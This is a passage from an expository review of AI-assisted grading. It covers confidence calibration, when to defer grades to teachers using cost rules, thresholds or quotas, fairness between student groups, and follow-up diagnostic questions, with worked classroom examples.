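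Part of the disagreement may come from the recalibration, which Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues didn't do. The two teams also computed token probability differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of method can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical. A school would therefore have to test the measures on its own graded answers rather than rely on either study's result.

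Cong and colleagues got their best results by combining measures. Their method groups the roughly 456 set-aside answers by meaning and checks whether human graders gave the answers in each group the same grade. Mixed grades suggest that answers of that kind are hard to judge. A classifier combines this signal with the three confidence measures and the length of the answer. When the system deferred the least certain 40% of answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 70.4% to about 90%. In the class of 30, the teacher would get 60 answers, and about 9 of the 90 kept grades would be wrong.

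If the 60% of grades that were not deferred are 90% right and the whole set is 70.4% right, then only about 41% of the deferred grades are right. Since there are only two possible grades, reversing the deferred ones would have been more accurate. The classifier seems to have learned from human grades where the language model tends to go wrong, so that it works partly as a second grader and does not only measure the language model's uncertainty. That makes it valuable, but it needs a few hundred graded answers first, which a new assignment does not have.

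Li, Filippov and colleagues tested 14 ways of turning five repeated runs into an uncertainty score, using 14 models and 14 sets of answers in subjects from chemistry to essay writing. The entropy of the grades did best on average. Unlike the majority share, which is the proportion of runs that gave the most common grade, entropy also reflects how the other grades scatter. If five runs give 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 for one answer and 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 for another, the majority share is 60% for both, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first and 1.37 for the second. Entropy was only slightly better at separating right grades from wrong ones, with an average rank of 4.7 out of 14 against 4.8 for the majority share.

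Measures that compare the written explanations instead of the grades ranked between 7.0 and 10.0. The order reversed for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader in the study, whose explanations were coherent enough for differences between them to be informative. Li, Filippov and colleagues suggest counting grades when a model is weak and comparing explanations when it is strong. The best measure varied more between questions than between models.

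### CHiL(L)Grader

Most of these studies cover only the confidence score. CHiL(L)Grader, which Raikote and colleagues released in March 2026, also covers the rest of the teacher review process. They built it on Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and it works in five steps.

1. The developers train the model on answers that humans have graded, then choose $T$ using a separate graded set.

2. For each new answer, the model computes a score for every possible grade. Temperature scaling turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable grade becomes the prediction.

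3. The system accepts the prediction if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise a teacher grades the answer.

4. The system retrains on the teacher's grades, mixed with older answers to similar questions so that the model doesn't lose what it learned before. In a trial that left out the older answers (with a different model), quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fell from 0.863 to 0.025, which is close to chance.

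5. The system recalculates $T$ from the answers it accepted and moves on to the next batch.

Raikote and colleagues tested the loop on three datasets. The first has about 4,000 exam answers from a master's course in data mining, graded out of 5, 8 or 10. The second, SciEntsBank, has elementary-science answers graded from 0 to 4, and every test question was new to the model. The third, EngSAF, has 5,798 answers from 25 engineering courses, graded from 0 to 2. The table gives the results after one or more rounds of retraining, but for EngSAF it gives only those from the last round.

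| Answers | Rounds of retraining | Coverage | QWK, accepted | QWK, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 1 | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| Elementary science | 1 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| Elementary science | 2 | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| Elementary science | 3 | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 3 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 3 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

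The model graded accepted answers better than deferred ones in every row, so its confidence was informative. According to the abstract, QWK is at least 0.80 across the three datasets, but only two of these rows reach that level, with coverage of 35.1% and 44.6%. No elementary-science row reaches 0.80, and after the second round the accepted grades there were only slightly better than the deferred ones.

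The data-mining result comes from 131 answers, of which the system accepted 46, so a few different grades could change the QWK noticeably. Raikote and colleagues say they choose thresholds on separate graded answers, but the trials that informed the final design also include results on these 131, so 0.882 may be slightly too high.

A QWK of 0.882 also suggests closer agreement than there was. The published error rates imply that 21 of the 46 accepted grades matched the human grade, 20 were one point off and 5 were off by more. QWK penalizes small errors only lightly. An error of one point out of ten may not matter much on a homework exercise, but these were exams, and the threshold was only 0.4, so the system could accept a grade that was, by its own estimate, more likely wrong than right. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased the QWK to 0.916 but cut coverage to 17.6%, or 23 answers.

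Most of the high score came from choosing which answers to keep rather than from better grading. Before retraining, the system accepted 97.7% of a first batch of data-mining answers, with a QWK of 0.721. On the second batch, after retraining, the QWK for all answers, accepted or not, was 0.719 on questions seen in training, up from 0.705, and 0.474 on new questions, up from 0.365. Retraining therefore helped mainly with new questions.

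No teacher took part in the experiments. When the system deferred an answer, the researchers used the grade already in the dataset, so every correction was available immediately and counted as correct by definition. They leave testing in a live exam to future work.

### Confident errors

Wrong grades with high confidence are the hardest mistakes for a routing system to catch, and they're common. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) ran a 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each SciEntsBank answer and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. Even at the strictest setting, where all ten runs had to agree, the system accepted grades for 85.6% of answers, and 19% of those grades were wrong. For the class of 30, that would be about 128 accepted grades, 24 of them wrong.

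Suppose students are asked why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. One student writes, "Metal is at a lower temperature because its particles are closer together and store less thermal energy." The answer is fluent and uses the unit's vocabulary, but it is wrong. Deng and colleagues found that their model was more generous than human graders on a five-category scale and often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. In a few cases it gave credit for an answer that was just the word "solution", apparently by filling in the missing reasoning from the reference answer, although it rejected more than 90% of such attempts to fool it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) points out that a small change in wording, or even punctuation, can change the score an answer deserves, and that a language model may miss the change.

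Another student writes, "The spoon steals the warmth from your fingers quicker." This is correct but worded differently from the reference answer. When Deng and colleagues altered students' answers, swapping in synonyms reduced grading accuracy the most. Some of the swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the test exaggerates the problem. Full paraphrases made little difference to accuracy.

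Short answers may have the same problem. *A Multimodal, Uncertainty-Aware, and Transparent AI Grading Tool for Scalable Automated Grading* (Dias, Breazeal and Rogers, 2026) compared an AI grader with two human graders on 95 university assignments. On recorded mock interviews, the AI's score was below the human average for all 30 students, typically by about 15 percentage points. On written answers, it was typically about 11 points lower. The researchers suspect that the grader penalised correct answers for being less elaborate than the model answer, but haven't tested this directly.

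Dias and colleagues could not reliably find bad grades by checking whether three runs of the AI grader agreed. On the written answers and interviews, the runs disagreed slightly less, on average, for assignments where the AI was far from the human graders than for those where it was close. This pattern is what one would expect if the AI was harsh in the same way every time. The sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately with each other, so the result doesn't prove that agreement never works.

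A changed rubric can produce the same kind of error across a whole class. If a teacher starts requiring students to mention conduction for full marks, a model trained on last year's grades may still give full marks to answers that don't mention it. CHiL(L)Grader would be especially vulnerable because its standard prompt contains the question, the answer and the maximum grade but no marking criteria, so a change in the criteria alone would not appear in the prompt. Confidence also tends to be less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on general questions, one model's confidence had an ECE of 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones.

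A confidence threshold can't separate right grades from wrong ones when both have the same confidence. If the model gives an incorrect grade to the answer about the spoon that steals warmth, with 96% confidence, and correct grades to fifty other students' answers with the same confidence, any threshold either accepts all 51 grades or defers all 51 to a teacher. A threshold high enough to catch every confident error would defer nearly every grade. How strict the threshold should be depends on how much harm errors do and how much teacher time reviews take.

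Grades can be well calibrated overall and still be much less accurate for some students. If a model gives 100 grades with 95% confidence and 95 are right, its calibration on those grades is perfect. But if 10 of the answers use unusual wording and 3 of those 10 are graded wrongly, students who write that way face a 30% error rate, compared with about 2% for the other 90. Temperature scaling wouldn't change the confidence scores for either group, because average confidence already matches overall accuracy.

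Retraining on teachers' corrections can repair an error if some examples of it reach the teacher. If the model grades some of the "steals the warmth" answers with 60% confidence, the teacher corrects those, and the retrained model may then also correctly grade similar answers that it had misgraded with 96% confidence. Retraining can also adapt the model to a changed rubric if enough of the affected answers fall below the confidence threshold. This is probably part of why Raikote and colleagues saw more improvement on new questions than on familiar ones.

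If the model always makes a certain error with high confidence, the teacher never sees or corrects it. The last step of the CHiL(L)Grader loop has a related problem, because recalculating $T$ from accepted answers requires knowing which of those grades were right. The researchers had human grades for these answers, but a school wouldn't, because nobody checks accepted grades. If the system counted all its accepted grades as right, accuracy would appear to be 100% at every level of confidence. The smallest available $T$ would then give the lowest ECE, because it pushes confidence towards 100%, and the system would send fewer answers from the next batch to the teacher. A random audit of accepted answers would supply the missing grades.

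## Deciding which cases go to the teacher

A school can use confidence scores to rank a class's 150 grades from most to least doubtful, but it still has to decide how far down the list the teacher should read. One way is to compare the consequences of keeping the system's grade, which may leave the student with a mistake, with those of deferring to a teacher, who has to spend time on the answer and may also get it wrong.

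### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the AI grade is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong grade, $r$ the cost of a review and $h$ the probability that the teacher's grade is wrong. Keeping the AI grade costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and deferring it costs $r + hL$. The system should therefore defer when

$$(1-p)L > r + hL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{L} - h$$

According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), the formal analysis of withholding predictions began with Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each withheld prediction. When a teacher reviews the withheld cases, that penalty consists of the teacher's time and the teacher's mistakes.

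Suppose a wrong grade does as much harm as losing 10 minutes of the teacher's time, a review takes 2 minutes, and the teacher errs 7% of the time. Sending a grade to the teacher then loses 2 minutes plus 7% of 10 minutes, or 2.7 minutes on average. Accepting an AI grade with 73% confidence also loses 2.7 minutes on average, because it has a 27% chance of being wrong. The school should therefore send the teacher any grade with confidence below 73%.

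The 10-minute figure is the hardest of these numbers to justify, because it has to cover consequences such as a student revising the wrong topic. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that costs are difficult to set when errors and rejections are measured in different units. A school can at least check how much the threshold changes when it tries other estimates.

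| Use (invented figures) | Cost of a wrong grade | Review time | Teacher error | Defer below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly quiz | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 7% | 73% |
| Practice quiz | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 7% | 43% |
| Final exam | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 7% | 90% |
| Final exam, slower review | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 2% | 88% |

If the practice quiz has only right-or-wrong marks, the system never defers to the teacher, because the more probable of the two marks always has at least 50% confidence. On the exam, giving errors more weight raises the threshold towards 93% but never past it. When the AI's confidence is above 93%, its grade is more likely to be right than the teacher's, so a school that wants greater accuracy has to improve the teacher's review.

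The threshold also depends on the teacher's error rate, and estimates of that rate vary. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (Schneider, Richner and Riser, 2022) cites rates of 0.5% to 6% for people doing repetitive tasks. *Work Smart* (Mieskes and Padó, 2018) compared human graders' right-or-wrong marks and found disagreement as high as 16.5% in one set of small-scale tests. If the teacher's error rate rose from 0.5% to 16.5%, the weekly quiz's threshold would fall from about 80% to 64%.

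Review times also differ between answers, and Mozannar and Sontag allow the penalty for deferring to vary by case. A muddled answer that takes 4 minutes to review has a threshold of 53%, while a clear one that takes 1 minute has a threshold of 83%. The rule can therefore keep an uncertain AI grade on a muddled answer but send the teacher a more certain grade on a clear one, which may surprise a teacher who expects to see the hardest cases.

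Confidence also ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose each mark off costs 10 minutes and the model gives two answers 2 marks with 75% confidence. For one answer, the remaining 25% is on 1 mark, so the expected cost is 2.5 minutes and the system should keep the grade. For the other, it is on 0 marks, so the expected cost is 5 minutes and the system should defer. (This assumes that the teacher's own mistakes are one mark off.)

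All these thresholds assume that the model's confidence is well calibrated.

### Threshold, target or quota

A school that trusts its cost estimates can set the threshold at 73%. Otherwise, it can set a target error rate for the AI grades it keeps, or a quota of answers for the teacher to review.

In this invented example, the model's confidence is well calibrated. In an ordinary week, the model has 95% confidence in 100 of the class's grades, 80% in 20, 65% in 20 and 50% in 10. A harder assignment changes those counts to 60, 30, 40 and 20.

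| Rule | Ordinary week: deferred | Error rate on kept grades | Harder week: deferred | Error rate on kept grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 73% | 30 | 7.5% | 60 | 10% |
| Target of 5% errors | 50 | 5% | 90 | 5% |
| Quota of 20% | 30 | 7.5% | 30 | 16% |

Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form for all three rules. The system ranks the cases by expected loss from error and sends those above a single cutoff to the teacher. It may have to choose at random among cases tied at the cutoff. In the harder week, for example, the quota has room for only 10 of the 40 answers at 65%.

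In the harder week, the target puts the whole burden on the teacher, the quota puts it on the students, and the fixed threshold splits it between them.

In the harder week, the school meets its target by sending the teacher 30 answers graded with 80% confidence. Using the weekly quiz's figures, each review takes 2.7 minutes and avoids an expected loss of only 2 minutes, so the 30 reviews produce a net loss of 21 minutes. The quota leaves 30 answers at 65% confidence unreviewed. Each has an expected loss of 3.5 minutes and would take 2.7 minutes to review, so skipping them produces a net loss of 24 minutes.

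A quota still makes sense if the teacher has time for only 30 reviews. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* recommends this kind of limit when nobody can say exactly how heavily to penalize a deferral but reviewers can handle only a limited number.

Some researchers choose a threshold without considering how long a review takes or how much an error matters. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* describes a system by Zehner and colleagues that maximises Youden's index. Applied to routing, this means choosing the threshold that gives the highest sum of the share of wrong grades sent to the teacher and the share of right grades kept. A practice quiz and a final exam would therefore get the same threshold if the model performed equally well on both.

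Schneider and colleagues let the teacher set one accuracy target for answers marked right and another for answers marked wrong, since failing a correct answer may be worse than passing an incorrect one. They used about 10 million answers from Classtime, an online assessment tool where two of the researchers worked. Their model was 86.5% accurate when it marked everything. With targets of 90% for "right" marks and 95% for "wrong" marks, it graded 62% of answers at 92% accuracy. When they raised the first target to 98% and allowed no correct answer to be marked wrong, it graded just over 10%. In the class of 30, these stricter targets would increase the teacher's share from 57 answers to about 135.

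A system that meets its target on average can still miss it in one class. To detect this, Schneider and colleagues suggest comparing the teacher's grades on deferred answers with the grades the system would have given. This needs no extra grading, because the teacher has to grade those answers anyway. If the system did much worse than usual on them, the school should also distrust the grades it assigned on its own. In a simulation, the check detected a drop of 20 percentage points in accuracy. It is much less useful for small drops, because accuracy on deferred answers was only weakly related to accuracy on the answers the system kept.

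### Learning where the teacher is better

The rules so far treat the teacher as equally reliable on every answer. Madras and colleagues give a medical example of why this can go wrong. A model that is bad at detecting one type of melanoma would normally pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting that type, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag express the comparison as a formula. If reviews take no time, the system should defer case $x$ when

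$$P(\text{teacher is right}\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(y\mid x)$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely grade $y$. Adding the review time gives the cost rule again, but with a teacher error rate that varies between answers. Suppose a teacher errs on 1% of badly spelled answers and on 20% of answers about a topic outside her subject. With the weekly quiz's other costs, the threshold is 79% for the badly spelled answers and 60% for the unfamiliar topic. She would therefore review a badly spelled answer graded with 75% confidence, but the system would keep a grade with the same confidence on the unfamiliar topic.

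Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the ordinary rule when the human's expected loss is the same on every case. A school would therefore gain from learning to defer, the more complicated method, only if its teachers were noticeably better at judging some answers than others.

Mozannar and Sontag train one network with an extra output for "defer" next to the possible grades, instead of training the grader first, estimating the teacher's accuracy separately and comparing the two. Each training example needs both the correct grade and the grade that the human gave. Training always rewards the network for choosing the correct grade, and rewards "defer" only when the human was right. The network then doesn't have to learn as much about cases that people handle well. Mozannar and Sontag expect this to help most with models that are small or have little data, which can't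 learn everything.

They tested the method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, using simulated experts in some tests. Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later researchers extended the method to several experts, so a school could in principle use it to choose between a teaching assistant and a head of department. The paper also notes that several of the training formulas are not guaranteed to find a perfect division of labour, even when the model is capable of one.

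For most schools, the main obstacle would be a lack of data. To learn where a teacher makes mistakes, the system needs many answers that have both her grade and a more reliable one, but an ordinary homework answer has at most one grade. Madras and colleagues suggest sampling decisions from many people, since research suggests that human decision-makers share tendencies. That would help the system learn which mistakes most teachers make, but not which topics a particular teacher is weak on.

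### Two early experiments in grading

Funayama and colleagues (2022) and Li and colleagues (2023) experimented with graders built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Those graders are now dated, but later work on grading follows much the same pattern. Mieskes and Padó had already sent answers to a human whenever three simple classifiers disagreed. For right-or-wrong marks, humans reviewed 7% to 28% of answers, depending on the dataset, and 8% to 18% of all marks were still wrong.

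Funayama and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on human-graded answers would also keep the error on new answers within a set limit. They used 10 English questions on subjects such as biology and 17 Japanese questions from a company's exams. They measured error as root mean square error (RMSE), which squares each mistake in marks before averaging, so large mistakes count heavily. In most settings, the final error was close to the limit. Three confidence measures did about equally well.

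The system kept fewer grades on questions where human graders disagreed. At the strictest limit, it kept twice the share of grades on questions with above-average agreement as on the others. Funayama and colleagues explain that a confident, correct AI grade can look wrong because the human grade on file is mistaken, and the system then sets a stricter threshold than it needs. They expect that, in practice, a human would recheck these confident apparent errors before the school settled on a threshold.

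Li and colleagues used physics answers from a unit on roller coasters, and their model graded each one as incorrect, partially correct or correct. They trained it on 6,956 older answers to other physics questions and 408 answers to the new questions, then tested it on 467 more. On its own, the model graded 61.75% of the test answers correctly.

They first tried a fixed threshold of 68%, chosen using graded development answers. Total accuracy was 80.1% on those answers but only 76.3% on the test answers. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict when the grader would be wrong. Its inputs were the probabilities of the three grades, the chosen grade, and the grader's accuracy on that question. A setting controlled how heavily the training penalised a failure to defer. Total accuracy was 77.97% with 24% of answers deferred at the standard setting, and 92.94%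 with 65% deferred at the most cautious setting they report.

This learned policy models only the machine. Li and colleagues also tried using the human coders' level of agreement on each question as an input, but it didn't improve the results.

Later graders need fewer graded examples to start, but the rules for deciding which cases go to the teacher have changed less. A large language model can grade a new question without any graded examples, whereas the graders used by Funayama and colleagues and by Li and colleagues needed hundreds. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that larger models improved more in accuracy than in calibration. A school may therefore no longer need human grades to train the grader, but it still needs some to choose a threshold. CHiL(L)Grader also retrains on the teacher's corrections, although Raikote and colleagues leave rules that balance workload against accuracy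 to future work.

### What the totals hide

Li and colleagues looked up the correct grade for every deferred answer, so 65% of the grades behind the 92.94% figure were right by definition. The first two columns of figures below are their test results, and the other three are calculated from them.

| Policy | Deferred | Total accuracy | Accuracy of kept grades | Total if the same share were deferred at random | Total with teachers at 93% |
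|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 27.1% | 76.3% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Learned, standard | 24.2% | 78.0% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Learned, cautious | 65.0% | 92.9% | 79.8% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

Under the cautious policy, the machine graded about a third of the answers and was right on only about 80% of them. For the class of 30, that would leave about 52 grades unchecked, of which 10 or 11 would be wrong.

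The random column shows how much human grading improves accuracy without the policy's choice of answers. Deferring 65% of answers at random and grading them perfectly would raise accuracy from 61.8% to 86.6%. Choosing which answers to defer added another 6.3 points. A poor routing rule can therefore still produce high total accuracy if it defers enough answers to a grader who never makes a mistake.

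Total accuracy is 92.9% only if teachers grade every deferred answer correctly. Li and colleagues give an average human accuracy of 93%. If teachers graded the deferred answers at that rate, total accuracy would fall to about 88%, five points below the 93% they would achieve by grading everything.

That estimate assumes that teachers are as accurate on deferred answers as on the rest. If the deferred answers are harder for people too, and teachers get only 85% of them right, the total falls to 83%. The estimate also assumes that teachers grade as well as the researchers who coded the answers, although the researchers did several rounds of coding and discussed their disagreements. Mieskes and Padó also assume perfect review in their results and acknowledge that this may be optimistic. They hope that teachers will be more alert when they have fewer answers to grade.

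Funayama and colleagues' limit has a similar weakness. It applies to all final grades, and they count every human grade as free of error. If the system defers three-quarters of the answers to teachers, an overall RMSE of 0.08 allows an RMSE of 0.16 on the quarter that the AI grades. A school that cares about students with AI grades should set its limit on those grades alone.

The deferral rate leaves out some of the human work as well. Li and colleagues' full dataset had 4,703 answers, and experts had already graded 1,322 of them to build and test the system. Under the cautious policy, they would have to grade about 2,199 of the remaining 3,381. That brings the total to 3,521 answers, a saving of 25% rather than the 35% calculated from the deferral rate alone. The saving would grow if the school reused the questions the next year, but a teacher who writes new questions every week might never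 save as much grading as the system took to build and test.

### One threshold for different students

A single confidence threshold for all students may still defer some students' work more often than others'. Mitton and colleagues found this in the Eedi data, where the clearest difference was between age groups. In Li and colleagues' study, the grader was most accurate and most confident when it marked an answer correct, and the learned policy was most likely to defer answers the grader marked incorrect. Under the cautious policy, deferral rates were low on only three questions, the three on which students scored highest in the first round of coding. This suggests that weaker students would have to wait for the teacher to grade their work more often than stronger students. Li and colleagues broke down their results by question but not by student, so they didn't test this directly.

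Suppose 50 of the class's 150 answers come from students who are still learning English. A threshold of 73% defers 15 of their answers, or 30%, and 15 of the other 100, or 15%. The English learners might benefit, because a teacher can understand unusual phrasing that the model handles poorly. They might also lose out, because they wait days for a larger share of their grades than their classmates do.

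How many of a group's cases the model should defer depends partly on the teacher. Madras and colleagues argue that a model should defer fewer of a group's cases if the human is more biased against that group than the model is, but more if the human has extra information that helps with them. They therefore judge fairness by the final decisions, including the human's, and add a penalty during training when false positive or false negative rates differ between groups. In their simulations, this approach could make the whole system fairer and more accurate, even with inconsistent or biased decision-makers. Their measure doesn't include waiting time, which a school would have to track separately.

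A school could use a different threshold for each group to make the deferral rates equal. With 30 reviews in total, the teacher would review 10 answers from the English learners and 20 from the other students. Suppose the five answers she stops reviewing have 65% confidence and the five she adds have 78%. With a teacher error rate of 7%, the English learners would get about 1.4 more wrong grades per assignment, and the others about 0.75 fewer. The overall loss is small, equivalent to about 6.5 minutes under the weekly quiz's assumptions, but most of the harm falls on the students the change was meant to help.

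Separate thresholds are easier to justify when the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy in different groups. If grades with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time for most students but only 68% of the time for English learners, a common threshold keeps some English learners' grades that the cost rule would defer. A higher threshold for English learners would correct this, but it would also increase their deferral rate, which is already higher than other students'. Equalizing the deferral rates would require lowering their threshold instead.

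Either change requires the school to record which group each student belongs to and to collect enough graded answers from each group. With 50 graded answers from a group, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A 12-point gap like the one in the example could easily be due to chance, so a single class can't provide enough data to set separate thresholds.

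## Asking the student another question first

When a system defers a prediction about what a student knows, the student is often still at the screen and can supply evidence that the teacher doesn't have. A fallback diagnostic collects that evidence with an extra question or a short quiz. The system then updates its prediction and either acts on it or passes the case to the teacher.

Mitton and colleagues sketch how this might work on a platform like Eedi. Predictions that vary little between dropout passes would go straight to the recommender. Those that vary a lot would trigger one of three fallbacks: a teacher review queue, an easier diagnostic question, or a mastery quiz on the relevant skill. They propose these as examples and have not tested them.

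A direct question might help because the model must often infer one skill from others. Each question in the Eedi data belongs to one of 1,463 narrow skills, such as using direct proportion to adjust a recipe, and only about 6% of the last 70 questions in a student's record tested a skill that had also come up in the first 30. But the data have only about three questions per skill, too few for a five-question mastery quiz on most skills.

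### What one answer can settle

Suppose Hana has just joined the school, and the system puts the probability that she can add fractions at 50%. A student who has mastered the skill still gets 10% of questions wrong through slips, and one who hasn't gets 25% right by guessing among four options. If Hana answers a question correctly, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of mastery:

$$P(\text{mastery}\mid\text{right})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.25\times0.5}=0.78$$

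| Hana's answers | Probability of mastery |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| One right | 78% |
| Two right | 93% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% |
| One wrong | 12% |
| Two wrong | 2% |

A right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 3.6, which is 0.9 divided by 0.25. A wrong answer divides them by 7.5, a larger change, because slips are rarer than lucky guesses.

By the same arithmetic, four right answers on a five-question mastery quiz would put Hana at 96%, three would put her at 45%, close to where she started, and two would put her at 3%. A pass mark of three would treat a score of three the same as full marks. Klingbeil, Van Norman and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in school screening, where researchers usually split scores into "at risk" and "not at risk". They reanalysed data from a maths screening study by dividing the scores into several bands and estimating how strongly each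 band should change the odds.

All these figures hold only if each answer is independent evidence. A student who misreads one question will probably misread a nearly identical one, so the second answer adds less evidence than an independent one would.

### Choosing the question

A useful question is one that students with and without the skill would answer differently. Expected information measures this as the average drop in entropy, in bits, that the answer will bring. If $m$ is the current probability of mastery, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances of a right answer with and without mastery, then

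$$I = H\big(m p_1+(1-m)p_0\big) - \big[m H(p_1)+(1-m)H(p_0)\big]$$

This is the same subtraction as in BALD, with two possible versions of Hana in place of the dropout passes. Here are some invented questions for her, with $m$ at 50%.

| Question | Right with mastery | Right without | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, four options | 90% | 25% | 0.34 bits |
| Medium, typed answer | 90% | 5% | 0.62 bits |
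| Much easier, four options | 98% | 80% | 0.07 bits |
| Much harder, four options | 35% | 25% | 0.01 bits |

Having the student type the answer makes lucky guesses rare and nearly doubles the information. The much easier question provides little information because almost everyone gets it right, which is a reason for caution about Mitton and colleagues' second fallback. Similarly, Ebenbeck (2023) found that adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers, were no more efficient when they started with an easier question than with one of medium difficulty. An easier question can still help show how far back the student's difficulty goes if it tests a prerequisite, such as finding a common denominator.

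Wrong answers can carry information too. In the Eedi data, each of a question's three wrong options corresponds to a particular misconception. Suppose Hana has to add 1/2 and 1/3. If she picks 2/5, she has probably added the numerators together and the denominators together. If she picks 2/6, she has probably found the common denominator but left the numerators unchanged.

Suppose the system assigns a 50% probability to mastery, 30% to the first misconception and 20% to the second. A student with either misconception picks the matching option 80% of the time, the right answer 10% of the time and each of the other two options 5% of the time. A student with mastery answers wrong 10% of the time, choosing each of the three wrong options equally often. If the system records only that Hana was wrong, the probability of the first misconception rises from 30% to 54%. If it records that she chose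 2/5, the option that matches the first misconception, the probability rises to 90%, which is enough to choose a lesson on that misconception.

Some questions are poor diagnostics for all students. Jiang and colleagues propose calculating how unpredictable the answers to each question remain after a simple model accounts for students' earlier answers. A high figure may mean that students are guessing or that the wording is ambiguous. It may also mean that the earlier answers lack some relevant information, and the question could then be a good one to ask. Someone should therefore read the question before removing it.

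### When to stop

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, gives a rule for when to stop asking. After each answer, the system updates the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{answers so far}\mid\text{mastery})}{P(\text{answers so far}\mid\text{no mastery})}$$

It declares mastery when $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, declares non-mastery when $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise asks another question. Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of declaring mastery in a student who lacks it, and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of the opposite mistake. If both are 10%, the limits are 9 and 1/9. For a student who starts at 50%, these correspond to mastery probabilities of 90% and 10%. Hana would pass after two right answers, while a single wrong answer would leave her at 12%, just above the limit for non-mastery.

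Wald's test can go on for a long time when the answers are mixed, so a school would need a cap on the number of questions. If half the students have mastered the skill, this version settles 72% of cases after two questions and 87% after three. Raising the cap to five would bring that to 97%.

Suppose the system defers 30 of a class's 150 knowledge-tracing predictions, each on a different skill or student, and follows up each one with a fallback diagnostic of up to three questions. The teacher's list would shrink from 30 cases to about 4, but the students would answer about 68 extra questions, lengthening the quiz by nearly half.

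Adaptive tests also use other stopping rules. *A Comparison of Stopping Rules for Computerized Adaptive Screening Measures* looks at three, using a survey meant to identify at-risk students. One stops after a fixed number of questions, and another stops once the standard error of the student's score is small enough. The third predicts how much the next question would reduce the standard error, and stops when the predicted reduction is too small to justify asking it. The results suggest that this third rule may be the best choice for classifying students correctly.

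*Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule called predictive stability, which applies a similar idea to tutoring software. The software computes the chance that the student will get the next step right, once assuming she gets the current step right and once assuming she gets it wrong. When the two chances are almost equal, her answer will hardly change the prediction, so the software stops the practice. This can happen because she has mastered the skill or because she is stuck.

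### Evidence from two-stage reading tests

Schools already use multiple gating, in which every student takes a brief screening test and only those who seem to be at risk take a longer one to check the result. *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Early Elementary Mathematics Screener and Diagnostic Tool* traces the idea to Cronbach and Gleser. Researchers judge the procedure by its sensitivity, the share of students with real difficulties whom it identifies, and its specificity, the share of other students whom it clears.

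Compton, Fuchs and colleagues (2010) tried four two-stage versions of this approach with 355 first-grade children. They wanted to remove false positives, children who do badly on the first test but would become good readers anyway. *Collective screening tools for early identification of dyslexia* (Andrade, Andrade and Capellini, 2015) describes the most efficient version. The first stage was a 45-second test of reading nonsense words aloud. The second combined six weeks of repeated word-reading tests with a dynamic assessment, which measures how well a child learns when given help.

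Andrade and colleagues also summarise a later study of 783 children in 42 first-grade classes. The researchers took the six lowest scorers in each class, a total of 252 children, of whom 195 stayed to the end. They compared several second stages of screening, setting each to catch 91.7% of the children in this group who later had reading difficulties. Models that used only further word-reading scores had specificities of 26.5% and 43.9%. A one-off battery covering skills such as phonological processing, oral comprehension and non-verbal reasoning reached 67.3%, and adding the later word-reading scores raised that to 68.4% at most. Testing other skills was more useful than collecting more word-reading scores, which is a good reason to vary the questions in a fallback diagnostic.

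The battery cut the list from 195 children to 65, of whom 33 had dyslexia in fifth grade and 32 did not. Those counts imply a specificity of about 80%, not 67.3%, so the exact reduction is uncertain. The sensitivity of 91.7% does not count children with dyslexia whom the first stage missed.

Other studies found a less favourable balance. Klingbeil, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multivariate Universal Screening Procedures for Reading*, simulated gating with the records of 1,307 students in Grades 3 to 5. Gating raised specificity but lowered sensitivity. Forcht and Van Norman (2024), in *Comparison of screening methods for computer adaptive tests*, simulated gating for reading and maths with 13,009 students in Grades 3 to 8. Average specificity was 0.97, but average sensitivity was only 0.42, so the procedure missed more than half of the students it was meant to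 find. They concluded that the results did not justify using several tests.

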